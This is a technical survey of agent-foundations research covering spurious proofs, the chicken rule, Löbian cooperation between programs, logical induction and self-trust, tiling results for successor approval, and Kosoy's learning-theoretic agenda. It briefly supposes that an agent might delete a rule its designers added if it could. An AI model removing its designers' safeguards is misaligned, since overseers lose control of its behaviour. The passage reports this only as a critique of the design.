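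The agent may find such a proof, even though it seems that it never should. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
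5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

P is true, so PA has not proved anything false. The error is in using the "if" of logic to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently. Researchers call such a proof spurious, since its conclusion about the $10 holds only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent can't discover the problem from experience, because it never tries that option.

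Nesov suggested a repair known as playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action. If so, it takes that action at once. If PA is sound, no such proof exists, because the agent would make its conclusion false. This also rules out spurious payoffs. If PA proved that taking the $10 led both to $10 and to $0, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $10, which a sound PA cannot do.

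Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) considers a simple class of agents that know the order of their own proof searches. It proves that the only search order that guarantees the best result begins, for every action, with a payoff at least as high as any possible one. Soares and Fallenstein's procedure starts with the best outcome, so it is safe when it reasons about itself, but not always when it evaluates another program. If it is asked what a program that always outputs "Low" should do, it may recommend "Medium" even if "High" pays more. This is because Peano arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", so anything follows from the assumption that it does.

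Benson-Tilsen found the repair unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could. The repair also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. If such an agent is certain that it will not take an action, calculating the expected payoff given that action means dividing by zero. A little uncertainty removes the division by zero but doesn't guarantee sensible answers. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that expects to turn right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits. It associates turning right with being broken, so it always turns left, even if the right-hand path is better.

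### Löbian cooperation

Löb's theorem helps in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so CDT recommends it even against an exact copy of the player.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play the game once after reading each other's source code. Earlier researchers had found that a program can safely cooperate with exact copies of itself. This cooperation is fragile because adding a comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, as Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016).

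Barasz and colleagues' FairBot cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Slepnev was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other, though it might seem that they could just as well both defect, each for lack of a proof about the other. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates".

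1. From the programs, PA proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves A and it proves B. By step 1, both are then true.
3. PA can carry out step 2, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
5. Each program finds the proof it is looking for and cooperates.

An agent deciding whether to trust a successor could not prove □A → A, because a proof that an action is good does not make it good. A FairBot cooperates because it has found a proof, so here the implication follows from how the programs work. The proof found by the agent that takes $5 also makes the sentence it proves true, but its designers did not want that sentence to be true.

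The two FairBots need not share code, and they can even use different formal systems, provided both include enough common reasoning. Critch extended the result to programs that examine only proofs up to a limited length, so the extended result does not depend on an oracle. No program can score more than 2 against FairBot, and a copy of FairBot scores exactly 2, so neither player gains by switching to another program. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses this derivation.

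FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, even though it could get 3 points by defecting. PrudentBot, another program by Barasz and colleagues, avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof it uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs the axiom when its opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA alone cannot prove that no such proof exists. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory sense in which any such program is the best overall.

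### A world known in advance

All these agents start with a correct description of their situation. Slepnev's agent has the code of the universe, and FairBot has the code of its opponent. An agent using functional decision theory needs a graph of everything that depends on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that working out such a graph from observation is perhaps their largest open problem.

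Dai's original proposal does allow for uncertainty. For example, its agent can predict the colors of balls drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The best policy gives red a probability equal to the share of red balls remaining, as a Bayesian would. But the designers wrote the urn's program and gave it to the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which a small agent in a large world cannot do.

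In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time without ever having played. An agent that did not know this would have to learn it over repeated games, and Kosoy and Appel later posed the puzzle in that repeated form.

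## Logical induction: trust learned rather than proved, 2016 to 2018

Learning first replaced proof in a narrower problem than Newcomb's, that of how sure an agent should be of a mathematical fact it has not yet worked out. Ordinary probability theory gives no useful answer. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". The laws of probability therefore require an agent to be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit.

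*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. It requires only that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited money by betting against the reasoner at bounded risk. The standard does not fix the correct probability for any sentence on any given day.

### A market in mathematical sentences

A theorem prover works through the consequences of a theory such as Peano arithmetic (PA). By day n it has produced a finite list of theorems, Dₙ. A reasoner gives every sentence φ a probability Pₙ(φ), which it can revise each day. This probability is also the price at which the reasoner has to buy or sell shares in φ. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, so a probability of 0.75 means a price of 75 cents.

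A trader is a program that places orders each day in response to the prices so far. It is efficient if it produces its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The value of its holdings depends on which sentences are true, and Dₙ does not settle all of them, so on day n the holdings can have several possible values. A trader exploits the market if these possible values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound.

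**Logical induction criterion.** No efficient trader exploits the market.

A reasoner that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. A reasoner that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever would fail it. Suppose a trader buys one share a day and the theorem prover proves the sentence on day 10. Until then the shares could still turn out to be worthless, so the trader could lose at most $4.50. From day 10 every share is worth $1. By day 1,000 the trader is $500 ahead, and its gains keep growing.

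A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. If φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 in every case not yet ruled out. Prices therefore have to be consistent with the logical relations between sentences as well as with the theorems.

It is not obvious that any reasoner can meet the criterion, because the traders respond to the prices and the prices have to allow for the traders. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders profit by buying. Otherwise it is false and they profit by selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require a trader's orders to change continuously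 with the price, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher one does neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and looks for prices at which the large trader would not trade. This shows that a computable logical inductor exists. Its price for the example sentence converges to 50 cents.

### Prices that run ahead of proof

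A reasoner could eventually give every theorem probability 1 by waiting for the proofs, but a logical inductor can give theorems high probability before finding their proofs. If an efficient program can write out a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ), the probability the inductor gives the nth theorem at step n, approaches 1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

For example, a very slow computer program might always output 0, 1 or 2 even though no general proof of this exists. Each case, "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2", can be proved by running the program on n. The theorem prover may not finish that run until long after day n, but the inductor becomes nearly certain of the nth case by day n, once n is large enough. If its price for the nth case on day n fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, collect the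 dollar and start again. The trader would never risk more than a dollar and would make at least 5 cents each time, so the total profit would grow without limit.

When no efficient method can find a pattern, the inductor learns frequencies. If late digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it gives "the nth digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

Garrabrant and colleagues applied the same reasoning to consistency. Suppose PA is consistent, and let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. On day n, an inductor working from PA assigns some probability to the claim that PA proves no contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer, and this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for ZFC, a much stronger theory, if ZFC is consistent. But "PA is consistent" covers proofs of every length, and its probability stays strictly between 0 and 1 even in the limit.

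### The self-trust theorem

An agent that trusts its own thinking should not expect its later opinions to be wrong in a predictable direction. Logical inductors satisfy this condition in the limit, where their current probability for a sentence matches their current expectation of its later probability.

Expecting one's later probability to equal today's is too weak a condition to count as trust. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner that gives φ a probability of 50% and is certain that it will later learn whether φ is true. It is also certain that it will then give φ a probability of 0 if φ is true and 1 if φ is false. The reasoner expects a later probability of 50%, the same as today's, but it would be foolish to defer to its later self.

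A stronger result rules this out. Let f be a deferral function, which maps each day n to a later day f(n) and can be computed in time polynomial in f(n). Let φₙ, pₙ and δₙ be efficiently computable sequences of sentences, probabilities and small positive numbers.

**Self-trust theorem.** For every logical inductor,

Eₙ[1(φₙ) × Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)].

Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n, and 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if false. Ind is 0 when the later probability is clearly below pₙ and 1 when it is clearly above, and it rises gradually from 0 to 1 over an interval of length δₙ. The sign ≳ means the left side is at least as large as the right, except for a shortfall that vanishes as n grows.

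Suppose pₙ is 90%, and the inductor assigns a 50% probability to its later self being more than 90% sure of φₙ. The theorem requires it to assign a probability of at least about 45% to the combination "φₙ is true, and my later self is more than 90% sure of it". Dividing 45% by 50% gives 90%, so if the inductor learned that it would later be more than 90% sure of φₙ, it would be at least about 90% sure of it now. The perverse reasoner does not meet this requirement, because it assigns the combination a probability of zero.

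Ind must change gradually because of sentences like "my later probability for this sentence is below 90%". A reasoner told, with no margin of error, that the later probability is at least 90% knows that the sentence is false, and should not defer to that probability. The theorem avoids this case by giving the inductor only approximate information about its later probabilities.

### What the theorem gives in place of soundness

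M₁ could not approve a copy of itself without a proof of soundness that Löb's theorem rules out. Without any such proof, the inductor treats a high probability that it will assign later as good evidence of truth, because a trader could profit if it systematically distrusted its later probabilities. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, since the inductor does not prove that its later beliefs are true.

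This partly achieves Vingean reflection, because the present self defers to a later self that has had more time to think and may have reached conclusions the present self cannot foresee. The present self can also defer directly to a self in the very distant future, so it doesn't need the chain of successors used with κ, in which trust weakened at each step.

But the theorem is about beliefs, whereas M₁ had to approve a successor's actions. It also covers only later stages of the same inductor, not a new agent with a different design. It holds in the limit, with no useful bound on the error on any given day, so it cannot show that an agent is reliable enough for a billion modifications. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm was impractical and that it had no way of choosing which questions to work on. Kosoy later questioned whether a learning agent needed separate machinery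 for logic at all.

### Why regret looked like the wrong measure

The criterion already resembles a regret guarantee. A trader whose possible losses are bounded can win only a bounded amount, so the reasoner loses only a finite total by not having known that trader's strategy. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) found in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* that a seemingly simpler criterion, vanishing average regret relative to a set of forecasters, can be impossible to meet when feedback arrives later and later. Feedback is delayed in this way for a reasoner that predicts ever longer computations.

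In the example, a forecaster predicts a series of fair coin tosses. It makes one prediction about the first toss, ten about the second, a hundred about the third, and so on, and it gets no feedback about a toss until it has made all its predictions for that toss. If it gives heads a probability of q, it loses (1 − q)² when the coin lands heads and q² when it lands tails. No strategy has a lower expected loss than answering 50% every time, which loses 0.25 per prediction. The forecaster competes with two gamblers, one always certain of heads and the other always certain of tails.

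The table shows their total losses if the tosses alternate. The last column gives the 50% forecaster's regret per prediction, measured against the forecaster with the lowest total loss so far.

| Coin | Result | Predictions so far | Always 50% | Always heads | Always tails | Average regret of "always 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tails | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Heads | 11 | 2.75 | 1 | 10 | 0.16 |
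| 3 | Tails | 111 | 27.75 | 101 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 4 | Heads | 1,111 | 277.75 | 101 | 1,010 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Tails | 11,111 | 2,777.75 | 10,101 | 1,010 | 0.16 |

The latest coin always accounts for about nine tenths of all predictions, so one lucky guess makes up for a gambler's past losses. Whatever the tosses, the average regret of the optimal forecaster is at least 0.15 after the last prediction on each coin. No other forecaster can avoid the problem, because it would have to lean towards the correct side of every fair coin. Giving later predictions less weight helps in this environment, but the problem returns if the repetitions grow even faster.

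This is regret in hindsight, measured against the forecaster that did best on the actual tosses. The definition in the background section compares expected rewards, and by that standard the 50% forecaster has no regret, since each gambler loses 0.5 per prediction in expectation. The example therefore doesn't show that every kind of regret fails, but it does create a difficulty for a learner that has to find the good forecaster from past results, because the gamblers repeatedly have the best record so far.

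Garrabrant and colleagues replaced total loss with a narrower comparison. Their algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on predictions where they disagree, and counts a prediction only if it was made after the outcome of the previous one it counted was known. Each coin then counts at most once, however many predictions were made about it. EvOp scores each forecaster by its worst result against any other and follows the one with the best score, with small adjustments that keep the search finite. If some forecaster in the set is optimal on a certain kind of question, EvOp's predictions on those questions converge to the optimal ones.

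The tradeoff is that EvOp learns slowly. In the coin example, it needs more than 10¹⁸ predictions to get twenty usable comparisons, and the general bound grows so fast that calling it weak is, in the paper's words, "an understatement". EvOp also has no guarantee when the best forecaster available is good but not optimal.

Under the logical induction criterion, a trader exploits the market only if its possible losses are limited. A trader that bought one share in heads for every prediction, at 50 cents each, would have more and more money at stake before each result. Its possible losses would have no limit, so its lucky streaks would not count as exploiting the market.

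### From beliefs to actions

To make an agent out of a logical inductor, a designer has to add a rule for choosing actions. The obvious rule, to take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it, can fail because the inductor's estimates are reliable only for actions the agent takes often enough to provide feedback. An agent could avoid a good action forever because of a bad estimate.

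Designers can force the agent to try each action occasionally at random. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* lists problems with this fix. Over many decisions, even rare random actions can include a disastrous one. Random actions can also be harder for others to predict than deliberate ones. Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a partner of similar power that tries to imitate it, and both start by cooperating. The partner cannot foresee the random defections, so it cooperates when they happen, and each defection earns the agent 3 points instead of 2. The agent concludes that defecting earns more and starts to defect deliberately, which its partner can imitate.

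In June 2018, Appel published a restricted tiling theorem for an agent built on an inductor and explained why a more general one was hard to get. The agent chooses 0 or 1 on each turn, forever, and a utility function scores the whole sequence between 0 and 1. For any given margin, some finite number of opening choices determines the score to within that margin, so later choices matter less and less. The agent therefore rescales its utility as it goes to keep the current choice significant. It estimates the utility of choosing 0 and then continuing as itself, does the same for 1, and picks the option with the higher estimate.

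Suppose the agent could let another program, B, choose for the next c turns and then resume control. Under one main assumption, the theorem says that, in the limit,

expected utility of keeping control ≳ expected utility of letting B choose for c turns.

Here c is any fixed number, and B is any program that can efficiently produce its list of choices. The assumption is that the agent's estimate for "I take whichever action I choose" converges, at a known rate, to its estimate for the particular action it will choose. This must hold even if the agent imagines that its last c choices were different.

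The proof extends trust one turn at a time. For a single turn, B cannot do better, because the agent already takes the action with the highest estimate. For two turns, the agent considers its estimate on the next turn, when the single-turn argument will apply. What it expects now matches what it expects that later estimate to be, so it can adopt the later conclusion now. Repeating this step extends the result to c turns.

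The most serious restriction is that B must make its choices without reacting to the environment or to the inductor's prices. The agent can therefore predict everything B will do, so the theorem does not cover the case that made Vingean reflection difficult. It also does not cover a successor as powerful as the agent.

The number of turns is limited because c turns allow 2ᶜ different recent pasts, and the assumption has to hold for each. If the agent looked further ahead every day, new conditions could arrive faster than the old ones settled. Appel compared this to a swimmer who believes they would reach a distant island if they swam steadily, but stays ashore because they aren't sure enough that they would keep going at every stroke. As in the worry about a billion modifications, tiny doubts about each step can prevent trust in a long sequence.

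The utility function also depends only on the choices, so the agent can recalculate what any past choice would have earned. This solves the five-and-ten problem and leads the agent to refuse XOR blackmail. But the set-up cannot properly represent a predictor, and the agent learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent instead calculated expected utility given a sequence of actions, it would have to divide by the probability of that sequence. Ten independent actions that each have a 1% chance occur together with probability 10⁻²⁰, and dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies even tiny errors.

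Other obstacles concern what an agent knows about itself. An agent that forgets something may become a worse judge than it is now. An agent that has never rewritten its code has no experience of what a rewrite does. An environment may also simulate the agent's original program and punish whatever that program would choose. Changing the program is then sensible, so a theorem that ruled out the change would be wrong.

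### A successor that can copy its rivals

Two months later, Appel (2018), in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, tried a different approach. The agent's output on each turn consists of an action and a program that will choose on the next turn, so self-modification is part of every decision. Appel set out conditions under which an agent that maximizes expected utility would always choose another maximizer as its successor:

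1. The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the particular action the agent will take.
2. The environment is fair, in the sense that learning which program chose an action is not bad news about the result of that action.
3. The agent can work out what a rival program would do next, and can copy it.
4. The agent trusts its later expectations even under a supposition, provided that its later self will know whether the supposition is true.

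The first condition excludes some familiar agents. Suppose the agent picks heads or tails and wins only if a perfect predictor fails to guess its choice. A CDT agent keeps seeing that the other side would have won, so it ends up valuing heads and tails at 0.5 each while expecting "I take an action" to earn 0. An EDT agent values all three at 0.

Appel illustrated the third condition with an environment that rewards an agent for doing the "hamster dance". An agent unsure of the steps might prefer to hand control to a program that knows them. If the agent can find out the program's next move, it can make the same move and keep control.

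The proof assumes, for contradiction, that the agent expects more from some program B than from another maximizer. On the next turn, a maximizer would know B's move and choice of successor. It could copy both, so by its own estimate it would do at least as well as B. The present agent trusts that later estimate, so it cannot expect more from B.

This argument comes closer to Vingean reflection than the June theorem did, because the present agent needs to know only that the later maximizer will be able to copy B, not what either of them will do. The argument also looks just one turn ahead, so errors might not accumulate as they do for the swimmer.

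Appel still found the result unsatisfactory. The proof uses exact equalities, which a logical inductor only approaches in the limit. It also fails if the agent explores at random, because an exploring successor sometimes takes an action it knows to be worse. But without exploration, the agent's expectations about untried actions can become meaningless. Appel also did not know how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox, or cases where a future action affects the probability of an earlier observation.

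A commenter objected to the fourth condition, arguing that an inductor never becomes certain of some true sentences. Appel replied that the proof used suppositions only about the agent's own action, which the later self would have observed, but added that conditional trust in general now seemed less secure. The commenter also questioned the search over programs, because a large finite set of programs might contain nothing close to the best policy. Demski and colleagues later proved tiling results for expected-utility maximizers that use versions of UDT.

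Another comment on Appel's post pointed to a simpler way to handle the predictor that guesses heads or tails. An ordinary Bayesian agent that learns from rewards would come to believe that the predictor responds to the agent's actions. If there were no traps, the agent would value both options correctly, and for a similar reason it would take only one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem.

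## The 2018 restatement of the problems in learning theory

In 2018, Kosoy published a research agenda for restating the main problems about agents as problems about learning. The repeated Newcomb's problem also appears there as an example. MIRI helped fund Kosoy's work, according to Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (2023), but the agenda departed from the methods of MIRI's earlier papers.

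### The guarantee comes first

Kosoy first decides what a good agent should guarantee, and treats any particular algorithm as a way to show that some agent can meet that guarantee. The guarantee is usually a regret bound, an upper limit on regret that holds in every environment of some class. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, calls this approach desiderata-first. An algorithms-first researcher instead starts with an algorithm that might scale up to general intelligence and asks how to make it safe. Byrnes does this with the learning algorithms of the human brain.

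Slepnev's proof-searching agent was closer to the algorithms-first approach. Its rule for choosing actions came before anyone knew about spurious proofs, and Nesov's chicken rule was a later fix for them. Kosoy would begin with a requirement, such as vanishing average regret in every computable environment. The example of the heaven and hell buttons shows that no algorithm can meet this requirement, so the next step is to weaken it or add an assumption. Logical induction also began with a criterion, but it was a criterion for beliefs rather than a bound on lost reward.

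A regret bound can also be a safety guarantee, because if the reward reflects what people want, the bound limits how far the agent can fall short of it. Kosoy did not assume that anyone could write down such a reward, and a separate part of the agenda deals with how an AI could learn people's values.

Kosoy still wanted proofs, because there may be only one chance to get a very capable AI right, and because without a theory it is hard to know how far experimental results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. In these proofs, a researcher shows that an algorithm has low regret in some model. Unlike M₁, the agent that runs the algorithm does not have to prove anything before it acts, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise in the same form.

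Kosoy expected the first models to be grossly oversimplified and later ones to drop the unrealistic assumptions. Researchers first ask how much information an agent needs in order to learn. They then look for algorithms whose running time may grow polynomially with the number of hypotheses, and finally for algorithms fast enough to handle a realistically large set of hypotheses.

All this assumes that intelligence has a general theory. Kosoy cited as evidence that humans evolved in one kind of environment but can solve problems in very different ones, which would be surprising if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks. A commenter preferred a middle view, that intelligence consists of many innovations that each help a little across a fairly wide range of tasks. Kosoy thought this plausible, but expected only a few of them to matter for coarse measures of performance, such as whether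 a problem can be solved in polynomial time.

### Four defects of AIXI

The agenda starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal Bayesian agent, and lists four defects in it. One is that AIXI has no useful regret bound, because some computable environments contain traps.

Another problem is Cartesian duality, the assumption that the environment can affect what an agent observes but not the program it runs. In reality, someone could break into a robot's computer and change its software. This is part of what Demski and Garrabrant meant by calling agents like AIXI dualistic. Kosoy proposed treating any event that destroys or rewrites the agent as a move to a state the agent can never leave. The reward for that state is the expected utility of the world continuing without the agent. This turns the problem into one about traps, but the agent can't learn about such a state by visiting it, because it would no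 longer exist to use what it learned.

Irreflexivity is Kosoy's name for an agent's inability to include anything as complex as itself among its hypotheses. AIXI, for example, has no performance guarantee in a world that contains another AIXI. Limiting the hypotheses to fast programs does not help, because an agent that works with all of them needs more computing power than any one of them. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the agent is "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space", and compared the difficulty to the self-referential paradoxes of logic. For instance, an agent that hears a prediction of its own action may do the opposite.

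The last defect is that AIXI resembles a CDT agent and so seems likely to fail in Newcomb-like problems.

| Defect | Old problem | New formulation | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traps | When should an agent approve a successor, if approving a bad one is irreversible? | Some actions cause large, permanent losses, and the agent does not know at first which ones | Average regret still vanishes, given an advisor who knows the dangers or an assumption about the environment |
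| Cartesian duality | How should an agent reason about itself as a part of the world that it and others can change? | Destroying or rewriting the agent leads to a state it never leaves | The regret bound covers these states, although the agent cannot learn about them by visiting them |
| Irreflexivity | How can an agent reason about a successor too smart for it to predict? | Every hypothesis is simpler than the agent, but the environment may not be | The agent has a performance guarantee in environments at least as complex as itself, and several such agents reach sensible outcomes together |
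| Decision-theoretic paradoxes | What should an agent choose when it has a full description of a predictor? | The agent has to learn how its rewards depend on its choices | Its reward approaches that of the best policy, such as taking one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem |

The match is approximate. MIRI's technical agenda had listed realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, and Kosoy did not translate that list item by item. Logical uncertainty has no row because Kosoy treated an agent's limited ability to work out consequences as a result of its limited computing time. Irreflexivity is broader than Vingean reflection because it concerns any environment too complex for the agent to model, whether or not it includes a successor. An agent could therefore have a good guarantee in such an environment without any particular reason to trust a successor.

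### Decision theory, solved or dissolved

Philosophers usually give the agent a model of its situation and ask which action is rational, whereas Kosoy's agent has to learn the model. If AIXI plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly, it finds that box B is usually full when it takes only B and usually empty when it takes both. It comes to favor a hypothesis in which taking one box makes the money appear, so it takes one box. It may still reason like a CDT agent, but the causes in its model are patterns in its experience, which do not have to match physical causes.

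Other Newcomb-like problems are harder to restate, because the environment contains a predictor that the agent cannot simulate. Kosoy's working hypothesis was that progress elsewhere in the agenda would mostly solve or dissolve decision theory. A solution to irreflexivity would let the agent learn about predictors, and an AI that learned people's values would also learn some aspects of decision theory. Self-modification would handle the remaining problems, once researchers had dealt with irreflexivity and Cartesian duality well enough to model it. An agent that can rewrite itself could presumably commit to a policy such as paying in counterfactual mugging.

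The hypothesis is most convincing for puzzles that an agent faces many times. In a single encounter, the agent has no earlier payoffs to learn from, and Schwarz's dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares is about what is rational in that case. Self-modification poses a similar problem. Soares and Fallenstein's CDT agent would not rewrite itself when a blackmailer already had its old code. A learning agent might discover over many encounters that refusing to pay leads to fewer threats, but it cannot learn the value of an irreversible change to itself through repeated trials.

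### A low priority for self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI builds a better one, had motivated much of the work on tiling. Kosoy gave it low priority, arguing that there was little rigorous support for the idea of very rapid growth through self-improvement and that the first general AI might not develop that way. The agenda contains only a few suggestions about it. One is to treat dangerous self-modifications as traps. Another is to model the possible versions of an agent as players in a game, with one version in control at a time. If any change of goal counts as a trap, the players might all have the same goal.

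Kosoy also asked what such an agent could still improve. Its first algorithm would already run in polynomial time and probably have a regret bound close to the best possible. The remaining gains might come from fitting the algorithm to the hardware it runs on. Each gain would speed up the search for the next until the agent reached the best possible implementation, and Kosoy left open whether growth could be exponential for part of the way. This picture is much less demanding than a chain of a billion successors that run on principles the first agent does not understand, because it assumes that the first algorithm is already nearly as good as any algorithm can be.

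### Choices that come only once

Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote the 2016 paper on learning with unbounded delays, objected to the agenda's reliance on regret bounds. The exchange began when Kosoy suggested that humanity may have avoided traps because its environment is fairly forgiving. A person or small group can rarely ruin everything for everyone, so human history is roughly like a series of episodes, each one lifetime long. Kosoy noted that this was not encouraging about the risks from AI.

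Taylor replied that people avoid traps by thinking, not just by learning. Nobody can test theories of nuclear deterrence by starting nuclear wars. Dealing with CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, took scientific and political knowledge that no one has at birth or could discover alone in a lifetime. In Taylor's view, guarantees of eventually optimal behavior suit limited tasks, but not steering a civilization.

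Kosoy answered that "learning" meant only that the true environment is unknown at first, and that a learner need not try everything. An agent that uses posterior sampling, for example, picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. If it is certain that an action is disastrous, it never takes that action. Taylor then asked about a less certain agent, one that gives a 5% chance to the hypothesis that nuclear war would be good because it would eliminate other destructive technology. Such an agent would have a 5% chance of starting a war each time it picks an environment.

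Kosoy thought that a suitable agent would discount the pro-war hypothesis early on, and tried to express this as an optimistic prior:

new weight of e ∝ old weight of e × exp(−β × regret in e).

The sign ∝ means the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, and β is the strength of the optimism. The regret is calculated for a slightly perturbed version of the policy that is best under the new weights, so the weights and the policy have to be consistent with each other. A peaceful policy has high regret only in environments where war is good, so those environments lose weight.

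The drawback is that the agent's plan can justify itself, as the heaven and hell buttons show. Suppose the perturbation is negligible, β is 3, and the agent initially gives a probability of 0.6 to environment Y, where button B is the good one. If the agent plans to press B, its regret is 1 in X and 0 in Y, and the formula raises the probability of Y to about 97%. If it plans to press A, the formula raises the probability of X to about 93%, which makes A the better choice. In both cases, the agent has learned nothing about the buttons. Kosoy considered allowing only the most efficient solutions, which would favor B here but leave the agent just as overconfident. Taylor called the idea a hack, like assuming that things magically end up lower than expected instead of having a theory of gravity.

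Taylor suggested that an agent could have a fixed prior, as AIXI does, and maximize expected utility, instead of being required to eventually do well in every environment of a class. If the prior is sensible, this may be the most we can require of an agent.

Kosoy replied that getting close to the best policy under a prior seemed computationally feasible for some learnable classes but not in general, though Kosoy had no proof. Kosoy's later status report, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), states more firmly that if traps are possible, even approximating the best policy is NP-hard for a small number of deterministic hypotheses. A fast general method would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems.

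Kosoy also argued that an agent with a fixed prior is guaranteed good results only on average over many imagined worlds, which does not explain why an intelligent agent does well in the actual one. An agent that thinks lifting its left arm might well send it to hell will never lift the arm, and so will never learn that doing so is safe. Early experimenters with electricity and chemical reactions arguably did not know enough physics to rule out destroying the world, but they had few other ways to make progress. Kosoy concluded that some optimism is probably part of rationality.

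Taylor thought evolution could account for an animal's good prior, since it tests many simple ones, but agreed that why any simple prior works well in this universe still needed explaining. Taylor suggested that it helps that physical laws are the same everywhere, that the effects of most local actions die out, and that small systems can serve as models of large ones, as a city can for a nation. Kosoy found these reasons plausible and took several to mean that the environment is effectively reversible as long as nobody disturbs it too much.

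Both positions therefore depend on an assumption that the agent cannot safely test. Taylor would put it in the prior, and Kosoy in the choice of a learnable class. Taylor's objection is strong for a decision as final as handing control to a successor. A regret bound helps only if its assumptions already exclude the traps or give the agent a safe way to recognize them.

### The problems in 2023

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* again starts from AIXI but arranges the problems under five headings:

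- limits on computing power;
- guarantees that hold whichever environment is the true one;
- goals that concern things the agent does not directly observe;
- Cartesian privilege, the special place that AIXI's hypotheses give to its own point of view;
- a theory for recognizing real agents and working out their goals.

The 2018 restatement now places both traps and irreflexivity under guarantees, treating irreflexivity as a case of non-realizability. Both problems are especially troublesome with several agents. Other agents remember what happened to them, which can make an action irreversible. If Alice simulates Bob simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein had tried to avoid this loop with agents that consult "reflective oracles". But there are many such oracles, and the agents must all use the same one, so in effect someone has to coordinate their designs.

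The heading of guarantees also includes a new difficulty, password guessing. Suppose an agent gets a reward only when it enters the right 20-digit binary password, and a wrong entry sends it back to the start. The environment has no traps and a short description, to which the password adds only 20 bits. But the agent can only guess, which takes about half a million attempts on average, and each extra digit doubles that number. Regret can therefore grow much faster than the length of the description. Kosoy proposes treating the password as chance rather than as knowledge that a good learner should acquire.

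Cartesian privilege is mainly about simplicity, despite sounding like Cartesian duality. AIXI prefers hypotheses with short descriptions in terms of its own actions and observations. Physicists, by contrast, look for simple equations about particles or fields. An equation for the colors of points on a person's retina would be extremely complicated.

Decision theory and self-modification no longer have their own headings. Newcomb-like problems appear mainly among the results, because infra-Bayesian hypotheses can represent them. These hypotheses grew out of the incomplete models that Kosoy proposed for irreflexivity in 2018. Some related questions moved into the study of how several learning agents might come to cooperate. The question of when an agent should approve a successor is not one of the key problems, although the status report contains no claim to have answered it.

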